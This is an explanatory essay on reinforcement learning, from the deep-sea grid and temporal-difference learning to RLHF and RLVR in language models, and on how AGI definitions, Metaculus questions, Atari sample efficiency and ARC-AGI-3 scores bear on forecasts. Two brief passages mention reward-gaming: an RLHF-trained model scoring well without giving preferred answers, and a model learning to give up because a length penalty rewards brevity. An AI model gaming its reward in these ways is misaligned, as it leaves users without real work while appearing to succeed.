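# How far reinforcement learning is from human-level general intelligence, and how to forecast when the gap might close

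## What reinforcement learning is and how it is used today

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought reward. Researchers first used it for board games and control problems. Since 2024 the companies that build large language models have also used it to train those models to reason, write software and operate computers. Some of these companies expect it to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs at human level on nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers' forecasts for AGI range from the late 2020s to 2050 and beyond, and they disagree partly because people use "RL" for two rather different practices.

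### The loop

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes the RL problem as an agent acting in an environment to collect as much reward as possible over time, without knowing beforehand how the environment will respond. One of its test problems, "deep sea", can be worked by hand on a grid of three rows and three columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and drops one row with each move, so an episode (one complete attempt, from first action to final reward) lasts three moves. In each cell it has two buttons, one for left and one for right, and which button does which varies from cell to cell. Moving left carries no penalty, and moving right carries a penalty of about 0.0033, but an agent that goes right all three times receives an extra reward of 1 at the end.

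The cell in which the agent stands is the state, the button it presses is the action, and the policy is the rule, usually a set of probabilities, by which it chooses an action in each state. To learn is to change the policy so that the return goes up. The return G is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards counted for less:

G = r1 + γ·r2 + γ²·r3 + …

The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the discounted rewards for three moves to the right add up to −0.0033 − 0.0030 + 0.8073, or about 0.80, and those for three moves to the left add up to 0. Going right is the better policy, even though each of the first two moves gives a negative reward.

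This toy problem contains both of the difficulties that recur in arguments about how far RL can go. One is exploration, which means trying actions whose value the agent does not yet know. An agent that presses buttons at random will go right three times in a row in one episode out of eight. On a grid with N rows the chance is 2^−N, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten rows and about one in a million billion for fifty. Meanwhile, the agent learns from the small penalties to keep left. Osband and colleagues ran three algorithms on grids of 10 to 50 rows, with 10,000 episodes for each. Only one, which was designed for exploration, coped as the grids grew. RL can therefore do better on such a problem than random trial and error would suggest, but the better methods have to be developed.

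Credit assignment means working out which action led to a delayed reward. In another of the group's experiments, the agent sees a signal at the first step and must act on it at the last step to get a reward. The task was designed to test memory, but the result also bears on credit assignment. An agent with a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step) did well on episodes of up to 30 steps but no better than chance on longer ones, because the training procedure passed corrections back through only 30 steps.

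Exploration is also dangerous outside a simulator. Matt Riemer, an IBM researcher interviewed in Brodsky's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, regards exploration as both RL's main attraction and its main limit, because an agent exploring the real world acts unpredictably and often needs to try far more things than a person would.

### From board games to language models

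An early and lasting answer to the credit problem was temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in 1988. The agent keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it can expect from each state s, and corrects the estimate after every move:

V(s) ← V(s) + α·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

where s′ is the next state and α is a small step size. The agent need not wait for the end of the episode to learn something. Once it has found the reward in the deep-sea grid, the last cell on the path acquires a high value, then the cell before it, and so on backwards over later episodes.

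Gerald Tesauro built a strong backgammon program on this idea in the 1990s. By 2015, DeepMind had combined it with deep neural networks to train agents to play dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players, in 2016. Sequoia Capital's *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence* describes how AlphaGo combined a network that proposed moves and a network that evaluated positions with a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned go, chess and shogi only by playing against itself, though it played far more games than any human does. Osband and colleagues at DeepMind took self-play in go as proof that a single self-taught agent could master a very hard game, but added that it was unclear whether the same kind of algorithm would drive a car well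 or manage a power plant.

The next large use of RL was in training language models. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word fragment) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has wide knowledge but does not consistently answer questions. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and that network's score serves as the reward. John Schulman led the RLHF work at OpenAI that produced ChatGPT (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). The weakness of the method is that the reward is only an estimate of human preferences, so a model can learn to score well without giving answers that people prefer.

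RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model's answers with a program instead of a guess. The program compares a maths answer with the known solution, or runs tests on a piece of code. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that the first results that convinced the company came in mid-2023. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published R1 and a variant, R1-Zero, which it made by applying RL directly to a base model without first training it on worked examples. Lambert, in his lecture *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, takes R1-Zero as evidence that RL at scale can by itself bring out step-by-step written reasoning. He adds that the main ideas were older, but that the software had since become stable enough and the base models good enough for them to work. Several sources say base models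 reached that point in about 2024. In November 2025 the *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* described RLVR as the dominant way of improving models after pretraining.

### One RLVR update

According to the newsletter SemiAnalysis, the ingredients are a question, an answer to check against, several attempts, and a signal that tells the model which way to change. In Lambert's example, the question is what all the prime numbers below 20 add up to. The model writes a group of answers, each with some reasoning and a final number. A program extracts each final number and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For R1-Zero, each group had 16 answers, according to *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of lecture slides by an OpenAI researcher.

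Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The training program then adjusts the network's weights to make the tokens of the right answers slightly more probable and those of the wrong answers slightly less probable, with a limit on how far a single update can go. It repeats this with the next batch of questions, for thousands of steps in a long run.

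This is the same loop as in the grid. The state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model. Lambert reports that Open-Reasoner-Zero, an early public replication, set γ to 1, so that a correct answer at the end of long reasoning counted in full. The episode is longer for a software task. The model types commands in an isolated computer, called a "sandbox", reads the output, and tries again until it submits its work for testing.

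RLVR still faces the problems of credit assignment and exploration. Credit assignment is crude because every token of a correct answer receives the same credit, including any wrong step that happened to do no harm. Exploration is difficult because the model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong or all right, since every score equals the average. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, a group of sixteen answers will all be wrong about 98% of the time. Developers therefore often test questions beforehand and keep those that the model gets right in roughly 20 to 80% of attempts. RLVR thus depends heavily on the base model to supply the first correct answers, help that the agent in the deep-sea grid did not have.

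What the model learns also depends on exactly what the reward counts. Brown's slides show R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length rising together, because longer working helped the model get answers right and so it learned to write more. The American company Reflection AI wanted short answers from its model Beam, so it penalized unnecessary tokens. Its chief technology officer, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that a naive penalty of this kind teaches a model not to solve the task, because giving up is shorter than working, and that his remedy was much more RL.

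### The place of RL in the models of 2026

Reflection AI's Beam is an unusually clear example of how training is divided between pretraining and RL. Pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 graphics processors, according to Thanh Niên's *Xuất hiện mô hình AI 500 tỉ tham số*, and the RL run took four weeks on 10,500 processors of the same type, so RL used at least 1.7 times as much processor time. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) adds that the run produced more than 100 million attempts in nearly a million RL environments (tasks with a setting to act in and a way of scoring the result), and that, by the company's account, scores were still rising at the end. Reflection AI is not a neutral source, since it says it believes RL at scale will open the next frontier of capability. Beam also scored below the best open Chinese models on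 a test of command-line work, with 80.1 against 90.6 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

Processor time also overstates how much of the effort goes into learning, because most of that time is used to generate attempts. For Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, generating attempts took 5 to 14 times as much computation as the training updates.

Even so, the change since o1 is large, and forecasters usually express such changes in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated in October 2025 that RL had added about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 put RL level with pretraining. Going from 1% to parity is a hundredfold increase, or two orders of magnitude, and Ord doubts that further tenfold increases will be worth the cost.

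None of these developers treats RL as a replacement for pretraining. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a reasoning model, states that pretraining gives the model broad knowledge and predictive skill, while RL teaches it to reason, use tools and follow people's preferences. Pachocki writes that better pretraining has made OpenAI's models much smarter even when they do no written reasoning. He also concedes that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Lambert describes the clean contrast between RLHF and RLVR as a teaching device, since developers now mix checked answers with written marking schemes and other scores. An argument that RL can only work where a program can verify the answer therefore addresses a narrower form of RL than the one developers use.

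### Two meanings of "current RL"

"Current RL" can mean RL from scratch, which starts from a network with no prior training, as AlphaZero did, or RL on a pretrained model, as in o1, R1 and Beam. In its report, Microsoft AI describes the RL stage of MAI-Thinking-1 as starting "from scratch", by which it means that the model had seen no examples of written-out reasoning. But the model had already been trained on more than 33 trillion tokens of text and code, so this is RL on a pretrained model.

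So a forecaster who says that RL is far from AGI may be making either of two claims. One is that a blank network learning by trial and error will not reach human breadth with any amount of experience we could feasibly give it. The record of game-playing agents is good evidence for this. But even if the claim is true, AGI could still arrive soon, because pretraining may supply the breadth that trial and error lacks. Riemer makes roughly this argument to Brodsky, saying that RL lacked enough understanding of the world to explore sensibly and that language models have begun to provide it.

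The other claim is that RL on pretrained models will stall. In Patel's discussion, Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, calls the transformer (the network design behind language models) plus RL "basically the current recipe" and wonders how far it is from the best possible learner. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra says it could fail if models excel at whatever people put into a training environment but never generalise much beyond it, though he thinks this is unlikely. Evidence for or against such a stall has to come from language models, and the number of games AlphaZero played is almost irrelevant.

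Some critics object to the pretraining half instead. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) argues that training a model to predict text favours memorised patterns over reasoning that transfers to new situations. In its example, a model told to write Python with lists numbered from 1 keeps numbering them from 0, as nearly all Python code does. On this view, models need more RL, starting earlier in training.

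The ambiguity can mislead optimists as well. Reasoning models combine pretraining with RL, and researchers have not settled how much each contributes to their success. Lambert lists as an open question whether RL discovers new abilities or draws out those already learned in pretraining. If it mostly draws them out, forecasting RL's progress largely requires forecasting pretraining's progress.

### What a forecast is

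A forecast of AGI should give a probability for each year and a probability that AGI never arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to 2027, 10% to 2028, 15% to 2029 and 20% to 2030. These add up to 50%, so the median date is 2030, and this is the number newspapers tend to report. Another forecaster might give 2% to each of the first three years and 44% to 2030. The median is the same, but the first forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and the second a 4% chance, a considerable difference to anyone who has to prepare for it.

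A smaller question that has already resolved shows why such a distribution should not be reduced to a single date. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put the median release date for Reflection's flagship model at 25 January 2027, with an 80% interval from mid-October 2026 to October 2027. The model, Beam, came out on 16 October 2026, more than three months before the median but just inside the interval. One result cannot show whether a forecaster's probabilities are sound. That takes many resolved questions, and the arrival of AGI will provide only one.

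## Deciding what counts as human-level general intelligence

Before giving a probability for each year, a forecaster must define the event being forecast, and that choice can move the median date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. The two dates ought to be close, because occupations consist of tasks and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The respondents evidently pictured something harder when asked about occupations.

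Most definitions of AGI count one of three things: performance across environments, breadth of cognitive tasks, or share of paid work.

### Performance across environments

The most exact definition uses the language of RL. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

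Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of the agent π, which chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions, observations and rewards. E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a chosen reference machine.

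Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits equally well and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple rules will do well under the formula.

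IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on this measure. It would collect nearly all the available reward in chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rate it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward. By the same reasoning, AlphaZero's trained chess network would score badly, but its training procedure would score higher because it learned three games. Anyone who applies the measure to RL must decide whether to rate the trained system or the method that trained it. Learning speed also affects the score, because an agent that learns slowly misses reward while it learns.

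Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because nobody can compute K. The length of a program that describes μ gives only an upper limit on K(μ). To prove that no shorter program describes μ, we would have to know what all the shorter ones produce, but some of them run forever, and no general procedure can tell whether a program will stop.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a practical substitute. Legg and Veness generated random programs, used each as an environment for a fixed number of moves, and averaged the agent's rewards. Short programs turn up more often in a random draw, so the method needs no separate weights to favour simple environments. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computation steps between moves, which removed about one in ten. The scores still depend on the programming language. A language built around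 lists can express list-like environments in short programs, which favours agents that handle lists well. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor altogether.

A more basic problem for forecasters is that the formula does not specify what score counts as human-level, so it defines no event whose date they could forecast. It also gives almost no weight to the environments that people care about most, since a hospital or a law firm takes a very long program to describe. The measure does explain well what "general" means.

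### Breadth of cognitive tasks

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, has since proposed a scale that refers to people directly. It has three levels, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony. Artificial superintelligence goes beyond full AGI. To pass Legg's proposed test for AGI, a system must first complete a comprehensive set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system must then search for months without finding a weak point. The search matters because developers can train a model for any fixed list of tasks.

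"Human" is a loose standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and that there is no agreed list of tasks or budget of resources for comparing them with a machine. This is a good argument against using "human-level" by itself, but a forecaster can answer it by specifying which people, which tasks and what budget.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard for human-level intelligence and adapts psychologists' tests to ten areas of cognition, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a severe weakness in storing long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues against averaging the scores, because strong areas then make up for weak ones. A system that scored 100% in nine areas and 0% in memory would average 90%, but its geometric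 mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) would be 0. Forecasters who extrapolate the average will therefore predict an earlier date than those who require the weakest area to catch up.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar than minimal AGI. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) quotes him as requiring all human cognitive capabilities, up to those of Einstein and Mozart, and physical skill. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, accepts this definition. Yet Hassabis has lately spoken of AGI arriving in about 2030, while Marcus expects no AGI this decade. Because they share a definition, their remaining disagreement is about evidence.

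### Share of paid work

Some definitions of AGI use jobs as the test instead of a list of mental abilities. Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel of experts and experienced forecasters uses a stricter standard. According to Lee's summary in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026), the system must outperform the top tenth of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

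A limit on cost can considerably change the date when a definition is met. A system that did an accountant's work perfectly at fifty times the accountant's fee would meet Alexander's definition but not LEAP's. The researchers' survey used an even stricter definition, which required machines to work "better and more cheaply" than people. Definitions based on work are easier to check against the economy than definitions based on cognition, but they are less informative about RL, because wages, regulation and the price of computation also affect whether a system meets them.

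### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses checklists. One of its members, Anthony (2020), opened the easier of its two AGI questions, on the first "weakly general" AI system. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four conditions for a single system:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize
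- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which test common sense through ambiguous pronouns
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

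So the question does contain a hard RL condition. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) includes a map of the game's first level. A player can complete the level after visiting 15 of its 24 rooms, so an agent that pursues only the reward for finishing it has no reason to visit the other nine.

At 60 frames a second, 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. *TopoExplore* (2026) tested two exploration methods on the game. Its own method reached the last of the 24 rooms in 60% of runs, and an older one, Go-Explore, did so in 62%. The successful runs took a median of 43 million and 42 million frames respectively. If these are frames of the game, that is nearly 200 hours, about twice the limit. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports "non-trivial performance" within 20 million steps, but that is far from exploring every room. Atari agents also commonly hold each action for four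 frames, in which case 20 million steps would take about 370 hours. On this evidence the condition has not been met, although some other system may have done better. A specialised program that explored every room within the limit would still not be enough, because the question requires one system that can also take the exam and talk about its play.

The 100-hour limit fits RL from scratch better than it fits today's models. A pretrained model may have been trained on guides to the game, and that training doesn't count toward the 100 hours. It would also be hard to prove that a model trained on much of the web had stayed within the limit on SAT papers.

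The harder question is about the first "general" AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the Metaculus criteria, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose it, and to assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions. It must also average 90% on a large set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The model car task requires robotics, so being able to do all desk work would not be enough. However, a confident and credible statement by the developers can settle the question without a demonstration.

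At the end of October 2025, the Metaculus community median was October 2027 for the weakly general system and June 2033 for the general one. On 26 July 2026 the medians were August 2028 and October 2032, and in late October 2026 they were 3 September 2027 and 8 November 2030. Over the year, the weakly general date moved later and then returned to about where it started, while the general date moved about two and a half years earlier.

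### The targets side by side

| Target | What it demands | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Four tests, including Montezuma's Revenge | September 2027 (median) |
| Minimal AGI (Legg, in The Decoder) | Cognitive tasks that most people perform | 50% by 2028 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Hard Turing test, model car, exams, programming | November 2030 (median) |
| Full AGI (Legg, in The Decoder) | The whole range of human cognition | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
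| AGI (Astral Codex Ten) | Able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 (median) |
| Machines better at every task (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) | Every task, unaided and more cheaply than people | 2047 (50% chance) |
| AGI (LEAP, in Lee) | Better than top experts in 90% of non-physical work, with a limit on cost | 2050 (median, if AGI arrives before 2100) |
| All occupations automatable (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*) | Every occupation, more cheaply than people | 2116 (50% chance) |

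Most of these rows differ in forecaster as well as target, so the gaps between their dates do not measure the effect of the definition. The comparisons that come closest are between dates that the same person or group gave for two targets. Those dates differ by about three years on Metaculus, three to six years for Legg and 69 years in the survey.

### Where comparisons go wrong

The most common error is to treat dates for different targets as a disagreement about AI. The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027", 23 years before LEAP's median. Lee points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody will be able to tell in a year whether the prediction came true. The AI Futures Project's dates are for a different event, the arrival of an "automated coder", a system that takes over the programming at an AI company. People also use different definitions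 when they judge existing systems. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considers AGI already achieved. He had in mind an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Huang and Marcus may therefore disagree less about what current systems can do than their verdicts suggest.

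Another error is to change the target once systems approach or meet it. Sceptics can do this by demanding something harder each time, and companies by declaring an easier target sufficient. Marcus quotes an interviewer who said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wished everyone would agree that we had already "whooshed by AGI". Asked whether he agreed, Hassabis answered "absolutely not". Targets also change without any such motive. The weakly general question once had "Artificial General Intelligence" in its title. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the harder question saved in March 2026, requires a 90% average on the exam with no minimum for each subject, an easier condition than the one in the Manifold version. A revision can be justified, since a system may pass a test without having the ability that the test was meant to detect. The honest course is to record that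 the old target was met and open a new question with its own date.

Forecasters also confuse a system that could do the work with one that is doing it. To prevent this, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Alexander's forecast shows how much the distinction matters. He thinks AI already has the raw intelligence for most knowledge work but is still confused, makes things up and is poor at acting on its own. It is also improving quickly on long tasks, so his median for when AI *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034. His median for the further delay until AI *does* half of them is 10 years, because personal computers took about 20 years to spread through most jobs and AI has so far spread faster.

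Adding the two medians gives roughly 2044, an approximation because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. The early end of his forecast changes even more. He gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance of a delay under three years. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. They probably aren't, because, as Alexander notes, a very capable AI could help companies adopt it. Still, someone planning for mass unemployment would be badly mistaken to read "25% by 2027" as a forecast about jobs.

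## Comparing how fast RL agents and people learn

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, counts a system as AGI only if it can learn any skill that a person can, and as efficiently as a person. A forecaster who accepts this definition needs to know the sample efficiency of RL, meaning how little experience it needs to reach a given level of skill. In principle, an agent can be compared with a person by dividing the amount of experience the agent needs to reach a chosen level of skill at a task by the amount the person needs. People disagree about where to start counting, because an adult who picks up a new game already has decades of other experience, and a language model has already been trained on much of the web.

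### Atari in two hours

DeepMind's 2015 Atari agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), trained on 200 million frames of each game, which is about 926 hours, or nearly 39 days, of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The professional games tester who set the human scores had about two hours of practice on each game, so the agent had roughly 460 times as much experience.

Strictly, sample efficiency compares how much experience learners need to reach the same skill, but DQN's 200 million frames were a fixed budget for every game. On some games it passed the tester long before using up that budget, and on others, such as Montezuma's Revenge, it never came close. Later researchers instead fixed the amount of experience and compared scores. Their usual test, Atari 100k, allows 400,000 frames on each of 26 games. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) explains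 that this amounts to 100,000 decisions of four frames each. That is about 1.9 hours of play, slightly less than the tester's practice and one five-hundredth of DQN's experience.

Researchers express each result relative to the tester:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the tester scores 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the reference scores, which show why the choice of average matters. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points and the tester earned 30.5, so an agent with 300 points gets a normalised score of 10.4. In Private Eye, random play earns about 25 points and the tester earned 69,571, so an agent with 100 points gets 0.001. The mean of the two normalised scores is 5.2, or about five times human level, although the agent has learned almost nothing about Private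 Eye. A median or an interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores, is harder to inflate in this way.

EfficientZero (Weirui Ye and colleagues, 2021) was the first agent to outscore the tester on this budget, with a mean of 194% and a median of 109%. It learned a model of each game and used it to search possible continuations before acting, much as AlphaZero searches using the known rules of chess. Its successor, EfficientZero V2, still held the record in July 2025, according to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*. The agent in *DyMoDreamer* (2025), which also learns a model of the game, reached a mean of 156.6% but a median of 71.3%, so it did worse than the tester on at least half the games.

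Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) report the newest result, from November 2026, in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*. Their agent averages the estimates of five large networks and has an interquartile mean of 0.96. A single network of the same design, known as BBF, scored 0.84, and one network enlarged to about the size of all five scored 0.72. To save computation, they ran all three with fewer updates than BBF's best setting, so 0.96 is not the highest score to date.

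Much of this progress comes from using more computation so that agents need less experience. DQN updated its network once for every four decisions, while BBF works best with eight updates for every decision, 32 times as many. The five-network agent needed about eight times as much computation as a single network for its 14% improvement. The extra computation can be worthwhile where experience is slow or expensive to collect.

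On these 26 games, RL from scratch has gone from needing several hundred times the tester's experience to needing roughly the same amount. But the choice of games favors RL. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that the benchmark leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory, and Montezuma's Revenge is not among the 26. The tester is also a modest standard. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that some agents average more than 10,000% of the two-hour human score on Atari games and still fall well short of human world records. Designers also sometimes compensate for an agent's weaknesses. In Freeway, a game about crossing a road, an agent that acts at random will almost never get across within the budget, so DyMoDreamer uses almost deterministic action selection for that game alone.

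AlphaZero trained by playing 44 million games of chess against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 182,500, so AlphaZero played about 240 times as many. This ratio overstates what it would have needed to match a human master, because it ended up far stronger than any person. Still, sample efficiency matters little when the rules are known exactly and a computer can play thousands of games at once.

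### What people already know

The tester's two hours are a poor measure of how fast people learn from nothing, because people bring prior knowledge to a new game. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues built a simple platform game with ladders, a key and a door, which players finished in about two minutes. They then redrew it so that in some versions a ladder or a key no longer looked like one, and in others objects did not stand out from the background. The hardest versions took players more than twenty minutes. The knowledge that mattered most was general, such as the expectation that a scene contains distinct objects and that things which look alike behave alike. An RL agent starting from scratch had none of this knowledge, so it was about as fast on most of the redrawn versions as on the original.

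Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster in that game. The full effect is probably larger, because the players still knew how to use a keyboard and that games have goals. The games differ, so we cannot simply divide DQN's 460 by ten, but any estimate of how much better the human learning algorithm is should first remove the effect of what people already knew.

An RL agent can acquire such knowledge too. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA in XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates tasks (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). Each task has a goal and some rules about objects, and some of the rules may be hidden from the agent. For instance, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both vanish and a new object appear. A wrong combination can make the goal unreachable. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds,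 after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory.

During training, AdA had between one and six trials at each task, and RL adjusted its weights to increase the reward it collected. An agent that experiments in the first trial and remembers the result does better in later ones, so AdA learned to do both. Researchers call this meta-RL, or learning to learn. At test time, AdA's weights stayed fixed and all further learning took place in its memory.

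The fast learning required very long training beforehand. The single-agent version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps, on tasks that a program selected from a pool of 25 billion because they were at the edge of AdA's ability. AdA makes 7.5 decisions a second, so the training lasted about 420 years of simulated time if each step is one decision, or just over a century if each step is one frame.

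On 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, extra trials improved AdA's score in more than 80% of cases. The team also designed 30 tasks by hand and gave them to AdA and to people who had practised in XLand. Both improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as people did. Their absolute scores are less comparable because the human players complained of lag. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is rarely needed in XLand. AdA also solved some tasks that people failed, probably because the controls were too demanding for them.

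AdA is good evidence that RL can train an agent to learn as fast as a person without any text from the web. The tool task suggests that this speed may not extend far beyond the kinds of situations in the training tasks. Language models have much broader training data, so testing how fast they learn requires tasks that none of them has seen.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation tried to build such a test. Its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games that come without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. She has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply this to a series of harder levels. The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and colours with a cultural meaning. They kept what they call core knowledge, such as the idea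 that objects persist or that some things pursue goals. A language model therefore gets little direct help from the text it was trained on.

The score depends on the number of actions a player takes. Reasoning between moves is free. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a, the agent scores

S = (h ÷ a)²

for that level, with a small, capped bonus if it beats the baseline. Twice the human number of actions earns 25%, and ten times would earn 1%. In a game of five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total, the second for 2/15 and so on up to 5/15, because the early levels are close to tutorials. An agent that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth therefore scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or 47%. The overall score is the average over all games.

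An average person would score less than 100%. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed the level, so people who gave up do not affect it. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

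Low scores are hard to interpret as well. To limit costs, the foundation stops an agent that has taken five times the human number of actions on a level. An agent that would have succeeded at six times the human number gets the same zero as one that would never have succeeded, so a score of 0.5% doesn't mean that a model needs 200 times a person's experience.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's revised figures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% later that month. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team credited Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC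 Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. OpenAI had explained in July that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving only a list of moves and brief notes, and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize now runs a Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and a Provider Adapter, which uses the developer's own memory features. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter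 with its reasoning setting at "none", far above its best result in the Standard harness, and warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

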